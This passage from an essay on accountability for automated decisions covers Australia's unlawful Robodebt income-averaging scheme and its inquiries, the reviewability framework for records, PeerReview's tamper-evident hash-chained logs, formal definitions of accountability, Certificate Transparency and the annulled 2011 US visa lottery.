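The law allowed averaging only as a last resort in very rare circumstances, according to Kyrou, a judge who headed the federal Administrative Appeals Tribunal when he gave this account. According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

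### Legal advice and tribunal rulings

The scheme was shared between the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that entitlement depended by law on the income a person actually received each fortnight, so averaging might be unlawful. In February 2015, officials told the two ministers concerned that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed that officials should develop the plan, including the necessary legal changes.

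By 3 March officials had written in a draft Cabinet proposal that no legislation was required and that the way income was assessed would not change. They did not mention averaging. Cabinet approved the proposal as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A royal commission later found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the legal position had reversed within weeks. Morrison rejected the finding.

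A recipient who disputed a debt could take the dispute to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which held hearings in private, usually without anyone from the department, and did not publish its decisions. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the first tier made 431 decisions questioning the use of averaging to prove income or a debt, and about 114 accepting it in the circumstances.

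In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to attend the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions ignored two of the questions. Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge his ruling, but it kept averaging and in later cases did not tell the tribunal about the ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of internal reviews, admitted in evidence that she had never read it.

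An appeal would have taken a case to the tribunal's second tier, which usually publishes its decisions. In May 2018 the department's advisers recommended against one such appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department justified continuing on the grounds that tribunal members did not all agree. The 114 favourable decisions give this argument some support, but a department that believes a legal question is open can appeal to settle it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes Justice Murphy's 2021 statement that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the rulings or appealing against them.

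Most of the elements in Bovens's definition of accountability were present. The tribunal could question the department, judge its conduct and set a debt aside. But each ruling applied to only one debt, and the department could ignore it when dealing with the next recipient. The head of the department had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, but according to the royal commission nobody told her about the adverse ones. The burden of proof made this worse, because a recipient who did nothing lost by default, while the department could continue the scheme even after repeated losses.

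The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government conceded, so no judge heard it defend income averaging. In November 2019 the court declared, by consent, that the debt was invalid because averaged income could not establish it. The government stopped relying on averages alone that month and announced refunds in 2020.

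### The inquiry, the settlements and the corruption findings

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations, including new rules for Cabinet proposals and a law on automated decisions. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted this passage in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, his statement on receiving the report. The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality became apparent.

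The commission's hearings also made public thousands of documents, many of which the government had not disclosed in an earlier class action. The government had settled that case in 2021 for A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest for certain people affected. The documents supported a further claim of misfeasance in public office, which applies when an official knows that an act is unlawful, or is recklessly indifferent to whether it is, and also knows of or disregards the likely harm.

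Two members of the class sought to reopen the settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to a new one. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is compensation. About 125,000 people will share it, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. They can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or an individual assessment of their losses. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028. Beach considered the misfeasance case stronger for the period after 2017, but because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any official committed the tort.

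SBS News' *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* reported that the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) had declined to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. The NACC later reversed course and began an investigation in April 2025. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two former officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015, while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, partly because a criminal court could not admit key statements made during the investigation,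 in which both had to answer questions about their conduct.

### Reviewability and its origin in judicial review

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) develop the idea of reviewability into a framework for automated decisions in companies as well as government. They derive the framework from English judicial review.

Judges have long reviewed human decisions without being able to observe an official's thinking. They ask whether the person the law names made the decision, whether she considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, whether her facts were accurate, and whether she appeared biased. Cobbe and colleagues argue that courts can ask much the same of automated decisions. To check relevance, for example, a reviewer would examine the factors the designers selected, the training data, the data entered for the particular person, and any output an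 official relied on. The reviewer usually would not need to understand how the model works internally.

The law made actual fortnightly income relevant, but the Robodebt system used an average instead. A reviewer with the statute and a list of the system's inputs could have identified the problem without reading any code.

Much research on accountability has focused on explaining machine-learning models, whose calculations even experts find hard to follow. Cobbe and colleagues think this work is useful but too narrow, because many problems begin outside the model, in the system's purpose, its designers' assumptions or the way staff use it. Relying on explanations also leaves the job of understanding and contesting a decision to the person affected, who often had no choice about being subject to it.

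The argument is persuasive for Robodebt, where the "model" was simple division. Officials could have explained exactly how they calculated the woman's A$5,850 debt without revealing that government lawyers doubted the method. That explanation would have shown her which figure to dispute, but she would still have had to work out for herself that the method was unlawful. It would not have helped the people who never appealed.

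### Six types of opacity

Cobbe and colleagues list six reasons why outsiders may be unable to see how a decision came about. They take five from earlier writers and add a sixth, unwitting opacity. The examples here are set in an imaginary benefits agency.

| Type | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Someone conceals the process, usually for commercial reasons | A supplier refuses to disclose its formula |
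| Illiterate | The reader lacks technical knowledge | A claimant receives the source code and cannot read it |
| Intrinsic | The machine's calculations do not correspond to human reasoning | A model combines thousands of weak signals into one risk score |
| Unwitting | Nobody realises that part of the process will matter | Staff keep the software's log but no note of why managers chose the rule |
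| Strategic | Someone deliberately presents information in an inaccessible way | The agency buries one damaging memo among 50,000 pages |
| Inadvertent | Someone does so by accident | The agency sends a tribunal raw database files |

Explaining a model mainly addresses illiterate and intrinsic opacity. Better record-keeping can reduce intentional and unwitting opacity, but an organisation that records everything risks creating strategic or inadvertent opacity. The claimants in the Horizon litigation had this difficulty with Fujitsu's incident reports. A mass of records about benefit claimants also endangers their privacy, and gaps in the records can make a fault seem to lie in whichever part of the process someone happened to document.

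For these reasons, Cobbe and colleagues want records to be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever will demand the account. A court deciding who should pay for harm, a manager checking that staff follow the rules and a claimant all need different information. An organisation should therefore work out who may have to answer to whom at each stage before it decides what records to keep.

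### The four stages, applied to Robodebt

Commissioning covers everything that leads an organisation to create the system. The records include the system's purpose and justification, the process it will replace, assessments of its legality and likely effects, supplier contracts and minutes of meetings. In Robodebt, these records would have exposed the illegality earliest. Anyone who compared the 2014 advice, the officials' February 2015 note to ministers and the March 2015 Cabinet proposal would have seen a serious legal objection disappear without explanation. Cabinet saw the proposal but not the objection. The Royal Commission recommended that proposals go to Cabinet with any legal advice on whether they need new legislation.

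In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that the law did not support income averaging, and the department never had the advice finalised. The Robodebt Royal Commission later recommended that departments document any decision to leave legal advice in draft, and their reasons.

In the next stage, model building, developers should record where the data came from, how they cleaned it, which methods they tried and discarded, and how they defined and tested success. Cobbe and colleagues pay particular attention to proxies, such as using a student's grade average to represent success at school. Robodebt involved no machine learning, so this stage would have consisted of writing and testing a rule. But average income was a proxy for actual income, and the designers could have tested how often averaging produced false debts by using it on people whose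 payslips the department already held. The test would not have settled whether the method was lawful, but a high error rate might have alarmed ministers more than a lawyer's doubts would.

During decision-making, the organisation records how staff and software reach each decision and what follows from it, including the inputs and outputs, the time, the software version, what the official saw, and how it told the person concerned. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the manual.

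For each Robodebt, such a record would have shown whether each fortnight's income figure came from a payslip or an average. Compensation now depends on this distinction. Under the 2026 settlement, the government must separate debts based wholly on averaging from those it later recalculated, and people whose debts were based on income details they had supplied receive nothing. Records of the consequences would have included complaints, hardship and reports of suicide. The settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

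The last stage, investigation, covers audits, inquiries and disclosures to outsiders, and what the organisation did in response. For Robodebt, the most important record would have been a list of tribunal rulings on averaging, with the department's reply to each. If the department's head had received such a list in 2017, it would have been much harder for her or her minister to claim ignorance. The Royal Commission recommended that both departments have a system for alerting senior officials to significant rulings.

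Other records would have changed very little. Better logs of individual debts might have helped more people win at the tribunal, but hundreds won without them and the department carried on as before. Even with a well-kept file, Cabinet would not have learned about averaging if the officials writing the proposal were determined to leave it out. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that transparency has limited effect without substantive means of accountability and control.

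Publishing Carney's ruling would probably have achieved more than any improvement in logging, because journalists and legal aid lawyers could have told other recipients that their debts could be challenged. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant. It can also compel an agency to attend a hearing, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. Cases that raise important issues can go to a senior panel, whose decisions other members must consider in similar cases.

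Kyrou believes that with these powers the tribunal would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017. He was defending reforms to an institution he led, and he concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling by settling the case. Even so, an agency that had to keep settling cases to avoid a public ruling would struggle to sustain a mass scheme.

### Objections: few litigants, secrecy and cost

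Critics have long objected that legal review depends on someone bringing a case. Keeping records does little to restrain an agency if nobody requests them. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Carney estimates that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts. Kyrou's figures imply a rate of about 0.13% among the 433,000 people affected. On either figure, almost nobody appealed. Benefit recipients are often poor, ill or disabled, and a lawyer may cost more than the debt.

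Amato's case was enough to bring down the scheme, but only after four years. It would be better to give the records to an auditor who can act without a complaint. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider creating such a body, with power to examine both the technical side of automated decisions and their fairness. It also said the government should consider the public-interest role of legal aid and community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding.

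Secrecy is harder to overcome. Governments keep legal advice and Cabinet papers confidential so that lawyers and ministers can speak frankly, and suppliers protect their software as intellectual property. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy because a third party owned the system. Officials may also stop writing things down if they expect outsiders to read everything.

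The Royal Commission nevertheless called for the repeal of the section of the Freedom of Information Act that exempts Cabinet documents. The government rejected this proposal, which it does not count among the recommendations. It accepted the 56 it does count, at least in principle, according to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*.

A decision can be reviewable even if some of its records are kept from the public, because a court or auditor may still examine them. But this depends on officials being honest with the investigator. Wilson misled the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation of Robodebt. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that public servants have a statutory duty to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

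Keeping records at every stage takes staff time and storage, even for systems that harm nobody. Cobbe and colleagues reply that organisations should keep only what is proportionate, but they did not test their framework on a working system or estimate its cost. In Robodebt, the decisive records were a few pages of legal advice that officials had already written. The scheme's two settlements could cost A$660 million, on top of the refunds.

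### Australia's plans for a law on automated decisions

Australia has no general law on automated government decisions, and Parliament has authorised them piecemeal. *Use of automated decision-making by government*, a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, identifies 46 instances of legislation authorising such decisions, with very different safeguards. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent framework under which agencies would explain their automated processes in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and make the underlying rules available to independent experts.

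The department's consultation closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework regulating federal agencies' use of automated decision-making (ADM) (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

Some narrower measures have progressed further. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose their use of automated decision-making in their privacy policies, according to the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making*. The requirement would have done little about Robodebt, because the public soon knew that a computer was involved, and disclosing its use would not have revealed that the rule it applied was illegal.

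The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns officials who prepare new laws that Senate committees will ask whether a bill lets a computer make discretionary judgements, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person", or apply fixed criteria where each case needs individual consideration. The question is sensible, but Robodebt's central error concerned a fact, how much a person earned in a given fortnight, and would have broken the same law if an official had made it by hand.

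The most developed proposal comes from outside the government. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions. People affected would have a right to a fast review, and for high-risk decisions a human would have to oversee the system and be able to override it. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) cites a recent dispute over aged care, in which staff could not override an algorithm's decisions on older people's funding for most of a year. After pressure from the Senate, the government allowed them to do so, but only where the result was "clearly incorrect".

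A right to override would have helped in Robodebt only if staff had known that averaging was unlawful and felt free to refuse it. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the bill would also implement the Royal Commission's recommendation for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. This proposal is more promising, because such a body, with access to the averaging rule and the legal advice, could have challenged the rule in 2015, before any recipient had to appeal.

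## PeerReview: logs that show which computer broke the rules

A hospital can block doctors from opening the files of patients they do not treat, but in an emergency a doctor may need such a file at once. The hospital can instead let her open it, record that she did, and investigate afterwards. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) uses this example to explain why accountability can be preferable to prevention. This approach works only if the record is reliable, and in the Horizon and Robodebt cases the organisations under suspicion kept the records themselves. Computer scientists have designed logs that outsiders can check without trusting whoever keeps them. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a general system of this kind, in which computers on a network audit one another.

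### Tracing misuse instead of preventing it

Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues argued in *Information accountability* (2008) that access control and encryption could no longer protect privacy, and that society therefore needed laws and systems to hold people accountable for misusing personal information, even if it was already public. Slides from MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, describe the aim as the ability "to determine what happened, and to pinpoint use that is inappropriate".

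Prevention often fails because nobody can tell in advance who will misuse something. *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011) gives the example of a company selling digital music or films. The company does not know which customers are pirates, so its copy protection restricts everyone, including people whose copying is lawful. Publishers of printed books did without copy protection for many years because they could usually find and sue anyone who copied on a large scale. The paper describes the same difficulty in wiretapping. An American agent needs a warrant to eavesdrop on a citizen, but often cannot tell whether the people communicating are citizens without first looking at the traffic.

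Tracing comes too late if the harm is irreversible. Haeberlen and his co-authors concede this for a cash machine that pays out money it shouldn't, or a network that deletes every copy of a file. The law also depends on somebody noticing misuse. *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner, 2025) gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested data from over 87 million Facebook profiles in 2014. Facebook was already under a US Federal Trade Commission order requiring regular outside audits, but the auditors missed the harvesting.

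Liao and his co-authors propose that designers assume a company may cheat in any way, but make sure it runs a real risk of being identified and facing legal consequences. They call this "covert-accountability". Their protocol, OTRACE, would let consumers track who holds their data and how it is used. The work is still in progress, but they say more about the legal half of the 2008 argument, including which laws would apply once there is no further technical evidence.

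### Hash chains

A log is poor evidence if its owner can edit it without being detected. The usual remedy relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any size into a short code of fixed length. The same data always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can work out the data from its code or find two pieces of data with the same code.

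In a hash chain, the code for each log entry depends on the entry and on the code before it. PeerReview uses this formula:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means "followed by". The code for entry *k* combines the previous code, the entry's sequence number *s*, its type *t* (such as "message sent" or "message received") and the hash of its content *c*.

Suppose the hospital's log has three entries, and Dr Baker alters the second to hide which file she opened. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

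| Original entry | Original code | Altered log | Correct code for the altered log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 Adams opens file 12 | a41c | 09:00 Adams opens file 12 | a41c |
| 09:20 Baker opens file 47 | 7e09 | 09:20 Baker opens file 48 | 19bd |
| 09:45 Clark opens file 30 | c352 | 09:45 Clark opens file 30 | d870 |

A reviewer checks the log by recalculating each code in order. If Baker changed only the text of the second entry, the reviewer gets 19bd, which doesn't match the stored 7e09. If she also replaced 7e09 with 19bd, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because the hospital's system calculated c352 from 7e09. If she recalculates the third code too, the log is consistent but ends in d870, and a reviewer who wrote down c352 the evening before will notice.

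The log is therefore tamper-evident, which means a reviewer can detect a later change, although nothing prevents it. He cannot tell from the final code alone which entry Baker changed or what it used to contain. For that he needs a backup or copies of the earlier codes.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, so it would have preserved the gaps in Horizon's log of privileged access. It cannot reveal that an entry was false when the system wrote it. And if Baker rewrites the whole chain before anyone else holds a copy of its latest code, the reviewer has nothing to compare the new chain with.

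### How PeerReview works

PeerReview deals with the last problem by having each computer send its latest code to someone else with every message. It was designed to detect "Byzantine" faults in networks whose computers belong to different organisations, such as those that route internet traffic. A Byzantine fault is any departure from the program a computer is supposed to run, whether the cause is a breakdown, a hacker or a dishonest operator.

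PeerReview illustrates the difficulty with a simple network in which each computer has ten units of storage to lend. Computer B lends eight units to C and then, before C has returned them, promises five to A. B has now promised thirteen units but has only ten. A and C can't detect this because each sees only one promise, which is within B's limit.

Every computer in PeerReview keeps a hash-chained log of its messages and signs them with a private key. When B sends A its promise, B logs the message and attaches a signed statement of its log's latest code. A checks the signature, logs the message as received, and returns an acknowledgement with a signed code from its own log. Each now has proof of what the other's log contained at that moment. A computer also cannot pretend to have received a message, because the log entry must include the sender's signed code.

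B could still keep two logs, one for A and one for C, each showing that it never lent more than ten units. To detect this, each computer has a set of witnesses, other computers assigned to check it. A and C forward B's signed codes to B's witnesses, which request from B all the log entries between the earliest code and the latest. If B has kept a single log, the entries form one chain that contains every code B has signed. If it has kept two, no single chain contains all the codes, and B's signatures on them prove that it kept more than one log.

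A witness then replays the log by running a reference copy of the program B should be running, feeding in the messages B received, and comparing the output with the messages B sent. The reference program would not have promised the extra five units, so the difference shows that B broke the rules. The program itself serves as the formal description of correct behaviour, so nobody has to write a separate one.

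A witness that finds such a contradiction permanently *exposes* B and passes on the evidence so that other computers can check it themselves. If B fails to answer a demand for its log or to acknowledge a message, the others only *suspect* it, because its connection may be slow. They stop dealing with B until it answers, which clears it of suspicion.

### Guarantees and assumptions

PeerReview guarantees that a correct computer is never exposed as faulty and never suspected forever. It also guarantees that if a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct one, the correct computers will eventually expose or permanently suspect a culprit. That culprit may be an accomplice that passed on the effects of the original fault.

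The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- Each computer's program is deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same outputs.
- Messages between correct computers eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying.
- Nobody can break the hash function or forge a correct computer's signature, and each key belongs to one known computer.
- Every computer has access to the reference programs.
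- Among each computer and its witnesses, at least one is correct.

Even then, the witnesses can check only messages. A weather station that reports a gale as a light breeze will pass every audit unless someone compares its report with another station's or with a satellite picture. Witnesses also read the log's contents, so Haeberlen and his co-authors advise leaving private data out of the part that PeerReview checks. This is a serious restriction for a hospital, although commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can let outsiders check some computations without seeing the data.

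The amount of work PeerReview requires depends on how certain the owners want to be that every computer has at least one correct witness. Suppose up to a tenth of 10,000 computers may be faulty. To be certain of catching every detectable fault, each computer needs 1,000 witnesses, since a smaller set might consist entirely of faulty computers. If the owners accept a small risk, they can use far fewer, such as ten chosen at random. The chance that all ten are faulty is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so the chance that any of the 10,000 computers has an entirely faulty set is about one in a million.

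### Tests and costs

Haeberlen and his co-authors added PeerReview to a network file server, a video-streaming system and a peer-to-peer email service called ePOST, and deliberately introduced some faults. In the email test, three computers worked together to hide a stored item by replying that it did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, and the service restored the item from its archive. In the video test, one of 100 clients tried to receive the stream without passing it on. When it refused outright to forward data, PeerReview exposed it and the other clients cut it off. When it forwarded data only under pressure from its witnesses, it received most of the video but had to send more traffic than an honest client.

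The overhead varied greatly between systems. A trivial request to the file server took 78 microseconds on average without PeerReview and 1,624 with it, mostly because of the signatures. This delay matters on a local network but hardly at all over the internet. With two witnesses per server, each server could handle only about a third as many requests, because it also had to replay the work of two others. However, it could postpone the replay to quiet periods. In the email service, five witnesses raised each computer's average traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second, and a year's log would fill just under 125 gigabytes.

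The designers estimated that the email service could grow to about 130 computers on the home broadband of the time with the strict guarantee, and to more than 10,000 if they accepted the small risk of missing a fault. The email figures come from replaying one day's messages among 25 users, so the larger estimates are extrapolations. The designers also chose the faults themselves, and nobody was really trying to defeat the system.

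Later systems are much faster. *IA-CCF* (2021) describes a shared ledger for groups of organisations. The ledger handles 47,000 transactions a second and gives each client a receipt that anyone can check against it. The system also assigns blame to the organisation that runs a misbehaving computer, which is more useful to a court than the identity of the machine.

### Formal definitions of accountability

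In *Accountability*, Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) generalised this kind of guarantee into a definition for any security protocol. A protocol has a goal, such as an election result that matches the votes cast, and a judge, which is a procedure that examines evidence and names the parties it blames. The judge must be fair, meaning it never blames an honest party, and complete, meaning it blames someone whenever the goal is violated. Küsters and his co-authors applied the definition to protocols for voting, auctions and signing contracts, and found unexpected weaknesses, including one that made a protocol unusable in practice until they repaired it.

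Verdicts vary in precision. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, allow verdicts such as "A misbehaved, and so did B or C", and reserve the term "individual accountability" for verdicts that identify particular parties as guilty. A judge that blames a group of fifty because one of them must have cheated can be fair under the definition, but a court could do little with that verdict.

The judge need not be an authority that everyone trusts. As Künnemann and his co-authors point out, if it uses only public evidence, anyone can repeat the calculation. But the judge seldom sees everything. Two dishonest doctors can share a patient's file over lunch, and no log will record it. For this reason, they ask the judge to identify only the parties whose misbehaviour *caused* the violation. A group of parties counts as a cause if it meets three conditions:

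1. The violation occurred, and everyone in the group broke the rules.
2. The violation would still have occurred if all the other rule-breakers had behaved honestly.
3. No smaller group meets the first two conditions.

If it takes two keys to open a file and two doctors use theirs together, neither alone is a cause, but the pair is.

The second condition requires the judge to decide what might have happened otherwise, which is harder than it looks. Suppose a doctor can obtain a forbidden file by signing a request, either alone or with the chief of medicine's approval. The two collude and use the second route. Under a simple test, only the doctor is to blame, because he could have obtained the file by himself. Most people would object that he actually obtained it with the chief's help. Künnemann and his co-authors can avoid this result by considering only alternatives in which the hospital's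 system follows the same steps as it did in fact. The mathematics is exact once someone has chosen which alternatives count, but that choice can determine who is blamed.

*Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026), a catalogue of security properties for automated protocol checkers, still defines accountability as the ability to identify the parties responsible when a security goal is violated.

Feigenbaum and her co-authors object that such definitions leave it to someone outside the system to hold the wrongdoer to account. They instead call someone accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever she violates it, there is some chance that she is or could be punished. She is punished if the violation, rather than bad luck, leaves her worse off than complying would have.

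Under this definition, nobody has to know who broke the rule. Their example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and the policy is to bid what the item is worth to you. If a woman values a painting at £100 but bids £120, and her rival bids £110, she wins and overpays by £10. If she bids £80 and her rival bids £90, she loses a painting she could have bought for £90, which is £10 less than it is worth to her. Lying never helps her and sometimes hurts her, so on average the auction punishes her for it, even though nobody learns that she lied.

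The example shows that a system can deter misconduct while protecting anonymity, but Bovens would not call this accountability, because the bidder explains nothing to anyone. The definition is also very permissive, since a hospital that punished one snooping doctor in a million would satisfy it. Küsters and his co-authors describe evidence that a forum could use, which is closer to the legal idea of accountability, though they leave the consequences to others.

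### Certificate Transparency

The best-known large deployment of these ideas protects websites. A browser relies on certificate authorities, organisations that issue signed certificates confirming that a key belongs to a particular site. Any authority the browser trusts can issue a certificate for almost any site, so one careless or compromised authority endangers nearly all of them. In 2011 an intruder obtained false certificates for Google from the Dutch authority DigiNotar, and someone used them to intercept the traffic of users in Iran.

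Google engineers responded by developing Certificate Transparency. Authorities submit certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate. The log builds a Merkle tree by hashing each entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash covers the whole log. Anyone can confirm that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries by checking about 30 hashes. Site owners, or services they hire, watch the logs for certificates the owners did not request.

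Chrome and Safari have required new certificates to comply since 2018, and desktop Firefox has done so since February 2025. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, scheduled its original logs to close in February 2026 in favour of a design that is cheaper to run. The number of entries is also rising because an industry rule cut the maximum life of new certificates from 398 days to 200 in March 2026.

Künnemann and his co-authors used software to verify that a model of Certificate Transparency provides accountability. Graf and his co-authors later analysed Certificate Transparency in a framework that lets it serve as part of a larger protocol. Neither proof guarantees that anyone will read the logs. In September 2025 it emerged that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve unauthorised certificates, the earliest in February 2024, for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service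 run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare, which sells certificate monitoring, had not noticed them. Fina said that it had issued them for internal testing. Microsoft was the only major browser maker that trusted Fina.

Certificate Transparency comes closer to Bovens's definition than PeerReview does, because browser makers act as a forum. They expect an authority that breaks the rules to publish a report on what went wrong and answer questions about it, and they can stop trusting that authority. In 2025, Google stopped trusting two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary, citing repeated failures and poor progress after earlier incidents. Chrome used the dates on the logs' signed promises to tell which certificates to reject. But the public log is only part of this process, because people at the browser makers ask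 the questions. Google also runs its own certificate authority while judging others.

### Reasons and bad rules

The formal definitions include no step in which the accused can explain their actions. A doctor who opens the file of a colleague's patient to save a life breaks the protocol, and so does one who opens it out of curiosity. A fair and complete judge will name both, and someone then has to ask each doctor why they opened the file.

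The judge may even name someone who did nothing. In the hospital model of Künnemann and his co-authors, a doctor becomes "dishonest" when an attacker learns her signing key and makes requests in her name. The verdict is correct within the model, but it identifies the key's owner, not the person who used it. This could have been dangerous in the Horizon case. Under PeerReview, a branch terminal's key would have signed any transaction that Fujitsu's staff inserted through it. Replaying the log might have helped the sub-postmaster by showing that the entry did not come from the normal program, but PeerReview would still have exposed her computer as faulty.

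The definitions also assume that someone has already set the right rule. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) notes that Küsters and his co-authors take the rules for assigning blame as given and complete. Haeberlen and his co-authors distinguish between the letter and the spirit of the law. If a storage network lets members declare how much space they will contribute, and allows zero, PeerReview cannot expose members who contribute nothing.

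In Robodebt, the program's own rules were unlawful. A witness that replayed the calculation for the woman who lost her job halfway through the year would have confirmed that she owed A$5,850, and exposed as faulty any computer that produced the correct answer, zero. The log would not have shown the officials who chose income averaging.

Horizon's duplicated cash deliveries would probably have passed the witnesses' check as well, if the reference program had contained the same bug. An independently written second version might have recorded the delivery once, exposing the error as a disagreement between the programs. Haeberlen and his co-authors noticed this benefit in networks whose computers run different versions of the same protocol. But the witnesses could only have reported that the two programs differed, and someone who knew how many bags of cash had arrived at Dalmellington would still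 have had to say which program was right.

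## The US visa lottery: proving that every applicant got the same rule

PeerReview's auditors can read the log they replay, and the program they use always gives the same output for the same input. A visa lottery meets neither condition, because its output has to be random and many entrants want to keep their applications secret. In 2011 the United States annulled the results of its visa lottery. The failure later became the main example in an influential article on how outsiders can check a computer's decisions while parts of them stay secret.

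### The annulled draw

American law sets aside 50,000 "diversity visas" a year for people from countries that have sent few immigrants, and the State Department must distribute them in random order. In *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how the draw was supposed to work. People entered online over thirty days, and the system numbered the entries from each region roughly in order of arrival. A computer then had to put each region's entries into a random order. The Department took 100,000 people from the top of these lists and let them apply.

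Almost 15 million people entered the 2012 lottery. The Department posted the results on 1 May 2011 and took them down four days later, after complaints that nearly all the winners had entered on the first two days. In fact, 98% had. If entries had arrived evenly, those two days would have supplied about 7% of the winners. About 22,000 winners had already seen their results. The Department voided the draw and held another in July. Most of the original winners who sued to keep their places were not chosen again.

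The program meant to randomise the entries instead took them in the order in which the system had stored them. When entries came in too fast to file side by side, the system left gaps on its disks and filled them later, which explains the other 2%.

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that the Department had used a commercial statistics package successfully for years. In November 2010 managers decided to replace it with a new program, which one contractor wrote, tested and ran. The tests checked only that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct, so a program that never shuffled the entries could pass. The company that operated the old package was still preparing to use it, and nobody told it about the new program until it was time for the draw.

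The appeals court upheld the annulment. Ilya Smirnov, who brought the case for the original winners, argued that the official explanation did not fit the results, but he had only estimates of how many people had entered each day. The court called his claim "little more than guesswork" and relied on two sworn declarations by the former head of the office responsible. The Department had answered to a court, but nobody outside it could check the draw. Applicants noticed the error because it was enormous. If an official had moved one favoured person up the list, applicants would have seen nothing unusual.

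### Procedural regularity

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, use the lottery to show how a government could prevent both problems. The article, by a group of computer scientists and lawyers, sets a goal that it calls procedural regularity, meaning that every case is decided under the same rule, fixed in advance. The idea comes from the American constitutional principle of due process, under which rules must apply generally and not target individuals. A system has this property if:

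- it applies the same rule to every case;
- its operator fixed and recorded the whole rule before knowing whom it would affect;
- a reviewer with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision;
- no interested party controls any random inputs.

The last requirement matters a great deal to diversity visa applicants. Some suspect the US government picks people it favours, and winners can face reprisals from those who assume they secretly helped American agencies. The Department therefore needs to convince people who never entered the lottery as well as those who did.

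### Why publishing the code is not enough

The most obvious remedy is to publish the program's source code. Kroll and colleagues argue that this is neither sufficient nor necessary.

Publishing the code is not enough for a lottery because the program usually takes its random numbers from the computer it runs on. In an essay for the LSE, Kroll mentions the time of day, hard-drive activity and mouse movements as typical sources. A reviewer who ran the published code again would get different winners, so she could not tell whether an official had run it once or rerun it until he liked the result.

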